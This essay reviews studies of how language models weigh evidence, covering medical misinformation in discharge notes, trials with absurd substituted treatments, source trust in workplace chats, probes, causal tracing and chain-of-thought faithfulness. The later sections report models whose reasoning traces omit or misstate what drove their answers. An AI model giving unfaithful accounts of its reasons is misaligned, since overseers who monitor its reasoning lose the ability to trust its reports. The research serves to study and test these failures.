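Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, put fabricated medical information into hospital discharge notes, simulated clinical cases and social media posts. They tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. In its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, instead reported nine models and more than a million prompts.

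Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall and almost 47% of those in discharge notes, but were less easily misled by social media posts. The difference could come from deference to doctors, but the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, length and subject. Putting the same false claim in both, at the same length, would show how much of the gap comes from the source.

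Some extra trust in discharge notes is also reasonable, because most of what doctors write in them is correct. As with expert endorsements, a test with only false claims cannot show whether 47% is too high.

The researchers also put the false claims inside ten kinds of fallacious argument, which Dennstädt describes in *Medical False Statements*. Most of these made the models more doubtful, but two made them more likely to accept the claims, according to the figures in *Medical Brief*. Acceptance was 34.6% when the prompt said that an expert had confirmed the claim, and 33.9% when it warned that disaster would follow if something happened. Both are only two or three points above the overall rate, so citing an expert mattered far less than the kind of document the claim appeared in.

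An appeal to popularity was among the arguments that generally made models less likely to accept a claim, whereas Schuster and colleagues found that models favour sources with more followers. The difference may be due to wording. A follower count appears as a neutral fact, while "everyone believes this, so it must be true" is a textbook fallacy, and a model that recognizes the fallacy may become less likely to accept the claim. If a researcher tests only one of these wordings, popularity could appear either to persuade models or to have the opposite effect, depending on the wording chosen.

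### Trials of toasters and poisons

MedEvidence tests whether models are sceptical of flawed trials. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested what happens when a trial's conclusion is absurd. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment everywhere it appeared, in the question and in the trials. The replacement was one of four things:

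- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex";
- a real medicine for something else, such as penicillin;
- an ordinary object, such as a bowling ball;
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin.

The design, results and statistics of the trials stayed the same, so a trial of a blood pressure drug could become an equally careful trial of bowling balls, with the same fall in blood pressure. For substances that are lethal in overdose, the dose given in the text was toxic.

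Nine models chose "uncertain" more often for the replacement treatments than for the original ones when they saw only the questions. When they also saw the altered trials, they answered much as they had for the original treatments, even when the replacement was a poison. This was true whether they chose from a list of answers or wrote freely. Instructions to be sceptical helped a little, but no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher than for the original treatments.

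Once they had the trials, the models rarely identified the problem in their written reasoning. In one case, a model objected that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. More often, the models did not react, or they reinterpreted the treatment to make it fit. One suggested that "SIM card" might refer to some flat, possibly absorbable material.

Mo and colleagues traced how this happens for only one word, "toaster", in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a probe to separate ordinary objects from medical treatments and applied it to each mention of the word in the altered trials. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. Unrelated sentences from medical trials, with "toaster" inserted at random, did not have this effect, so the medical setting alone does not explain the change.

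The researchers also tried two remedies on two small models. In the first remedy, another model checked the evidence beforehand and flagged anything implausible or dangerous. In the second, the small models answered from memory before reading the trials. Both remedies made the small models somewhat more aware of the problem, but the models still tended to accept the trials' conclusions.

### When following the evidence is the wrong response

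It was sometimes reasonable for the models to follow the altered trials, because the questions began with "Given these studies", which can be read as a request to report what the studies found. In a reading test, "lower" would be the right answer whatever the trials were about. The clearest fault in the models' answers is that they almost never included a warning, which a person asking about their own blood pressure would need.

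With nonsense words, following the trials is the right response on either reading, because a reader has no reason to think that a drug called blirbex doesn't work. Tests with invented drugs such as Quenavil depend on models following the trials.

The difference between blirbex and a toaster comes from prior knowledge. Suppose one in 100 false claims gets a convincing trial report because of fraud, error or a corrupted file. Such a report can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 100, or 20 decibans. For a new tablet with a 50% chance of working, it could raise the probability to 99%. If the chance that toasters lower blood pressure starts at one in a million, the same report raises it to at most about one in 10,000, so a reader should conclude that something is wrong with the report. A second trial of toasters would add little, because whatever corrupted the first probably corrupted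 the second too.

A model should still accept some evidence that conflicts with what it learned in training. Arsenic is a poison, but doctors use arsenic trioxide to treat a form of leukaemia, and heroin is a prescription painkiller in Britain under the name diamorphine. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomized trial overturned them. A model that always trusted its prior knowledge would have rejected those trials too. But a good trial should count for much more against an established practice than against the belief that toasters don't treat disease, because established practices are sometimes wrong and no toaster has ever treated a disease.

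A fairer test would have the model answer two questions about the same documents: what the studies found, and whether a patient should take the treatment. Its account of the findings should always match the trials, but its recommendation should follow them only when the treatment is plausible, as with a new drug but not mustard gas. Including trials that reversed standard practice and were published after the model's training would show whether it also revises its recommendations when it should.

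### Testing every level on one claim

A researcher could combine these methods to test how a model ranks the whole hierarchy of evidence. MedEvidence links real trials to the reviewers' GRADE ratings, and replacing a drug's name with a nonsense word keeps the model from using most of what it learned about the drug in training. The researcher would choose a review with high-certainty evidence, rename the drug, and write five short texts that reach the same conclusion: a summary of the review, a summary of one of its trials, a cohort study, an expert's opinion and a patient's story. The researcher would then measure how much weight the model gives each text, in decibans.

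The researcher could also write versions of the trial with the flaws that lead reviewers to lower a rating, such as missing results or a wide confidence interval. A model that responds only to the words "randomized trial" would give the flawed and sound versions the same weight. A model might still recognize a famous trial from details left in the text, such as the dose or the number of patients, so the researcher should also ask it to name the original drug.

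A comparison with published grades can show whether the weights are in a sensible order and whether each flaw moves them in the right direction. GRADE does not convert "high" or "low" certainty into a probability, so the comparison can't test whether the weights are the right size.

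## Deciding what the ranking shows about reasoning

A model can rank kinds of evidence sensibly without working out what makes one kind more reliable than another. Suppose it gives systematic reviews the most weight and personal stories the least. It may be favoring technical language, which reviewers use and patients usually don't. It may be applying a memorized rule about labels, such as "a review outranks a trial". Or it may be estimating how likely each piece of evidence is to mislead, given how someone produced it, which is what most people would call reasoning. All three explanations predict the same order for ordinary documents, so a researcher needs unusual ones to tell them apart.

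### Where the three explanations disagree

Suppose the reviewers of the migraine tablet say they left out every trial that found no benefit. Their text is still technical and labeled a "systematic review", but its conclusion is nearly worthless.

A personal story can also report a decisive observation. Suppose a review of laboratory tests concludes that no child under four can open the tablet's bottle, and a father writes that his three-year-old opened it in front of him. One case can refute a claim about all children, so the review is wrong unless the father is lying or mistaken.

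A researcher can also leave out the label "randomized trial" and describe the method in everyday words, saying that the doctors tossed a coin for each patient and nobody knew who had which tablet until the end.

| Document | Model responds to register | Model applies a rule about labels | Model judges how likely the evidence is to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a visible flaw | Keeps its weight | Keeps its weight | Loses most of its weight |
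| Story with a decisive observation | Has little weight, unless rewritten in technical language | Has little weight | Outweighs the review |
| Trial in everyday words, without its label | Loses weight | Loses weight | Keeps its weight |

A trial that keeps its weight in the last row doesn't prove that the model understands why randomization helps, because the model could recognize a randomized trial from the coin toss and apply its memorized rule. The flawed review and the father's story are better tests of that understanding.

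A model may also do all three to some degree. To estimate how much each matters, a researcher can write the same study in eight versions, with or without the label, in technical or plain language, and with or without a serious flaw, then measure the weight the model gives each version in decibans. If removing the label lowers the weight by 2 decibans, using plain language lowers it by 1, and adding the flaw lowers it by 0.5, the weight depends more on labels and wording than on quality. As with the observers' track records, the researcher should also test in a separate session whether the model recognizes the flaw.

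### Four sources in a workplace chat

In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley of Amazon test flawed and sound studies without labels, but include no anecdotes. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked a model for its best estimate. In one scenario, an investment team wants to know what share of its customers a software company keeps. A senior partner, a bank, an outside firm and the team's own analyst each give a figure. The other scenarios are about the return on an advertising campaign and how common a disease is in a county.

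The main comparison changes how the analyst supports the figure:

| Version | What the analyst adds to the figure of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only that it comes from "my churn model" |
| Suitable method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a standard correction for comparing several groups |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same method and a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
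| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same method and an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% |
| Misapplied jargon | A "heteroskedasticity adjustment" and other terms that don't fit the question, with or without a measure of fit |

With 2,400 accounts, the usual formula gives an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times too narrow, and getting one that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

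Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index (SPI), which they adapted from research on how people take advice:

> SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Suppose the other sources average 82%, the analyst's figure is 49% and the model's answer is 54%. The SPI is (54 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), or about 0.85. An SPI of 0 means the model's answer matches the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matches the analyst's figure. A model that averaged all four figures would score 0.25.

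The experiments consisted of more than a million trials, mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. These models are all older than the best models of late 2026. When the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.24 to 0.67 over the bare claim, depending on the model. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much to the method's influence as valid ones did, and misapplied jargon added little.

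The jargon result counts against the simplest form of the register explanation. In two of the three scenarios, the jargon version had a higher share of technical terms than the version with the suitable method, but it was much less persuasive. The models may have judged that the method in the jargon version did not fit the question. They may also have responded to concrete detail, since the jargon version gives less detail about the data.

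Other features of register do affect models. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in more and less confident language while keeping the content the same. Six models reviewing the papers systematically favoured the confident versions. Differences between native and non-native styles of English had a smaller effect, which varied between models. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions, so the models may have been penalising heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence. A reviewer could also reasonably take hedges as a sign that the authors doubt their own findings.

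### Finding a flaw and using it

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message by itself and asked it, as a statistical reviewer, to look for problems. Every model criticized every message, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Similarly, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its own answers that contained one, but also raised 40 false alarms on a set of 69 questions.

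The next table compares how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the flaw with how much the analyst influenced its estimates in the chat. Influence is the analyst's share of the total for all four sources, so equal weighting would give 25%.

| Scenario | Named the flaw when shown alone | Influence: method only | Influence: with valid statistics | Influence: with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
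| Customer retention | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Return on advertising | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Disease prevalence | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect impossible statistics but don't use this ability when they combine several sources. That conclusion fits some scenarios better than others. In the retention scenario, Sonnet gave the analyst no extra credit for the impossible interval, as Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did almost the same, while the other three models gave partial credit.

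The advertising experiment assigned seven of 14 regions to see the adverts. This can happen in 3,432 ways, so the test cannot give a *p*-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. No model named this flaw more than 23% of the time, even when it saw the message alone, so the models may have failed in the chat because they did not recognise the flaw rather than because they neglected it.

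The prevalence scenario gives the clearest evidence of neglect. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between the model's estimates and clinical data, although measurement noise limits the correlation to about 0.75. In the valid version, the analyst reported 0.71. Five of the six models named the flaw at least 75% of the time when they saw the message alone, yet all five gave the analyst more influence when the correlation was impossible than when it was valid. A reader who took the figures at face value would do the same, because 0.97 looks like a better result.

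The comparison still has a weakness, because the two tests differed in their instructions as well as in the number of sources. The models had to look for statistical problems in one test and estimate a number in the other. Asking the models for an estimate from the single message would show which difference matters.

Disclosing a conflict of interest also had little effect. In some chats, for example, an advertising agency reported a good return and had also asked for twice its fee because of it. The SPI changed by an average of only 0.018 across all such disclosures. A model that was judging how likely each source was to mislead should usually have responded more, although some disclosures were too vague to justify much change.

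### Instructions to verify

If the models can find these flaws, an instruction to check the figures might help. Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. Telling models to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent lowered trust in both valid and impossible statistics, by similar amounts in most models. The last instruction was a checklist that named the exact problems in the experiment, such as intervals too narrow for the sample. The table shows the SPI with and without the checklist:

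| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, no checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, because no model clearly lowered its trust in the impossible statistics without also lowering its trust in the valid ones. That description fits Opus and Sonnet, which became much more doubtful of valid statistics. But the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, though OLMo's change was small enough to be chance. The gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, which lost almost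 no trust in valid statistics. The checklist therefore helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, though in practice nobody could write one without knowing the flaws in advance.

### What probes can establish

Pradhan and Goley looked for the same distinctions in the activations of Qwen3 and OLMo. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of one topic. The table gives the average AUROC, where guessing scores 50%:

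| What the probe had to separate | Qwen3 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable method from misapplied jargon | 83% | 92% |
| Suitable method with and without statistics | 63% | 85% |
| Valid from impossible statistics | 52% | 56% |

The models' activations therefore contain a signal about the method that is similar across topics. Shared words can't explain it, because different scenarios had at most 17% of their jargon in common. The density of technical terms can't explain it either, since the suitable method had more of them in one scenario and fewer in the other two. The signal is more interesting than the one found by the probes for medical evidence grades, because a classifier using words alone could beat those probes.

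The missing signal for impossible statistics is harder to interpret. When the models saw the message alone, probes separated valid from impossible statistics with an average score of 87% to 88%. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the chat suppresses this signal. However, their average gives full credit to a probe that gets every answer backwards, as the one trained on prevalence did when tested on retention. The impossible figures for retention and advertising also have more decimal places than the valid ones, so the probes may have detected long numbers rather than impossible ones.

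Some of the information also remained in the chats. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on the retention scenario separated valid from impossible intervals with a score of 99.5%. Pradhan and Goley did not find a signal that works across topics, even with a more flexible type of probe, but no probe can prove that such a signal is absent.

A successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract some information from the activations. The model might never use that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

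### What causal tracing adds

Causal tracing does this in two steps. Pradhan and Goley first added random noise to Qwen3's representation of the words that described the analyst's method and statistics, which changed its estimate. They then kept the noise but restored the original activations at one layer, and measured how much of the original estimate came back:

> recovery = (restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy)

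They applied this formula to the expected first digit of the estimate, calculated from the model's probabilities. If the expected digit is 6.8 originally, 5.2 with noise and 6.4 after the restoration, the recovery is (6.4 − 5.2) ÷ (6.8 − 5.2), or 0.75.

Restoring the analyst's words had a large effect in the lower layers. From about layer 50 of 64, restoring the position where the model was about to answer had a larger effect. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the words had almost no effect, perhaps because the analyst's figure was then unremarkable regardless of how good the method was.

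Unlike a probe, these results show that the description of the method and statistics helped cause the estimate, but they don't show what Qwen3 computed from that description. Similar curves for valid and impossible statistics mean that both acted through similar layers and positions, but the computations inside those layers could differ. The measure is also coarse, because 71% and 79% have the same first digit.

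Pradhan and Goley also had to stop Qwen3 from reasoning before it answered, so their causal tracing cannot show what happens during several paragraphs of reasoning. The problem probably begins before the reasoning does, because models gave impossible statistics undue credit with reasoning on or off. Pradhan and Goley traced OLMo only on the retention scenario, where the pattern was similar but weaker.

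### Whether the reasoning reveals the cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this reasoning trace seems like an easier way to find out why a model preferred the trial. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace rather than bypassing it.

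Reasoning traces affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. Elements that had appeared in over 99% of normal answers then appeared in fewer than 15% of the answers from the two Qwen models. But a trace that influences an answer can still omit other influences on that answer.

The usual test is to add a hint towards a wrong answer, keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

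*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with more explicit hints, and the overall rates ranged from 40% to 90%. One hint tested the influence of authority by attributing the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. Models acknowledged this influence in 53.9% of 2,034 cases, according to a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes", put the figure at 97.3%. Nearly every trace seems to have mentioned the professor, but many did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Before calling a trace faithful, a researcher therefore has to decide whether mentioning the professor is enough or whether the trace must also give the professor's opinion as a reason.

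The answer a user sees can be less informative than the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Of these responses, 55.4% acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning, and 11.8% did not acknowledge it anywhere.

Newer open-weight models still leave influences out of their reasoning traces, especially when the cue comes from a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and counted how often the traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as one that fetches emails, than when the same text was in the user's message, with gaps of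 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. The paper tested preferences rather than evidence, but a model that searches for studies also receives them through tools and often has to infer their quality.

Register can also influence a model's decision without the model mentioning it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed the tone of loan applications and found that two Gemma models approved the formal ones 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often. The models rarely cited tone as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues note that an unmentioned factor can still be legitimate.

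Conversely, a trace can mention a cue that has little effect on the answer. In one of Pradhan and Goley's chats, the analyst reported 49% with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off", then gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52% to 55%. On retention, the models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of their traces, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those. These rates are rough because the language model that classified the traces and a human checker agreed on only 13 of the 32 traces that at least one of them marked as questioning the analyst.

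*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found something similar with questions that left out necessary information. Most reasoning models raised the possibility early in their reasoning that the question had no answer, but they seldom declined to answer it.

Explanations are still useful if researchers treat them as predictions to test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

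> (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.3. The actual scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its own criteria that other models' explanations lack. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

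The same method could help decide between the three explanations. If a model's stated reason for preferring a trial is that neither patients nor doctors knew who had which tablet, its preference should weaken when the researcher removes the blinding and leaves the label in place. If the preference does not weaken, the stated reason did not cause the choice, even though it sounds like an understanding of trials. Outsiders will probably have to run such tests for now, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

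### People use shortcuts too

The strongest reply to this is that people judge evidence in much the same way, and we still say they reason. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) compares models' reasoning to the fast, automatic part of human thinking, and argues that it is odd to expect models to solve problems that most people would make mistakes reasoning through. Pradhan and Goley themselves cite experiments in which a meaningless equation made research look better to people outside technical fields, and irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing. People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings but never gave position as a reason.

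It is also often sensible to trust a described method, because readers can't check every figure and someone who says how many accounts they examined has usually done more work than someone who gives only a number. The models' preference for the analyst with a suitable method is therefore not a sign of poor reasoning. A model can also reasonably endorse the analyst after noticing a suspicious interval, because a misprinted interval does not make 18 months of data worthless. Most people would miss the flaw in the advertising figures too.

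The reply is less convincing for disease prevalence. A busy reader might not check a correlation, but five models could usually find the problem and still gave the analyst more influence when the figure was impossible than when it was valid. Even a reader who suspected a misprint would have no reason to do that. The reply also doesn't undermine Schuster and colleagues' result with repeated tables, since showing the same table twice adds no evidence for any reader. Nor does it undermine the finding that some models recognize the better track record but don't use it.

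Models can also exaggerate a human sensitivity to wording. Guan asked six models, each answering as a particular survey participant, how confident they would be in a scientific belief after a trusted expert admitted not knowing how it worked. The models' confidence fell by 0.61 to 1.24 points on a seven-point scale when the expert said "It's unknown", and by 1.01 to 1.58 points when the expert said "It's a mystery". The human participants' confidence fell by 1.00 and 1.13 points, respectively. The two answers convey almost the same information, so most of the extra drop after "It's a mystery" is a response to wording.

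Pradhan and Goley tested only models, so none of this shows that people would have done better in the workplace chats. Giving the same chats to statisticians and to people without training would show which of the models' mistakes people also commonly make. The statisticians should also see the analyst's message alone, to distinguish flaws they can't find from flaws they can find but don't take into account in the chats.
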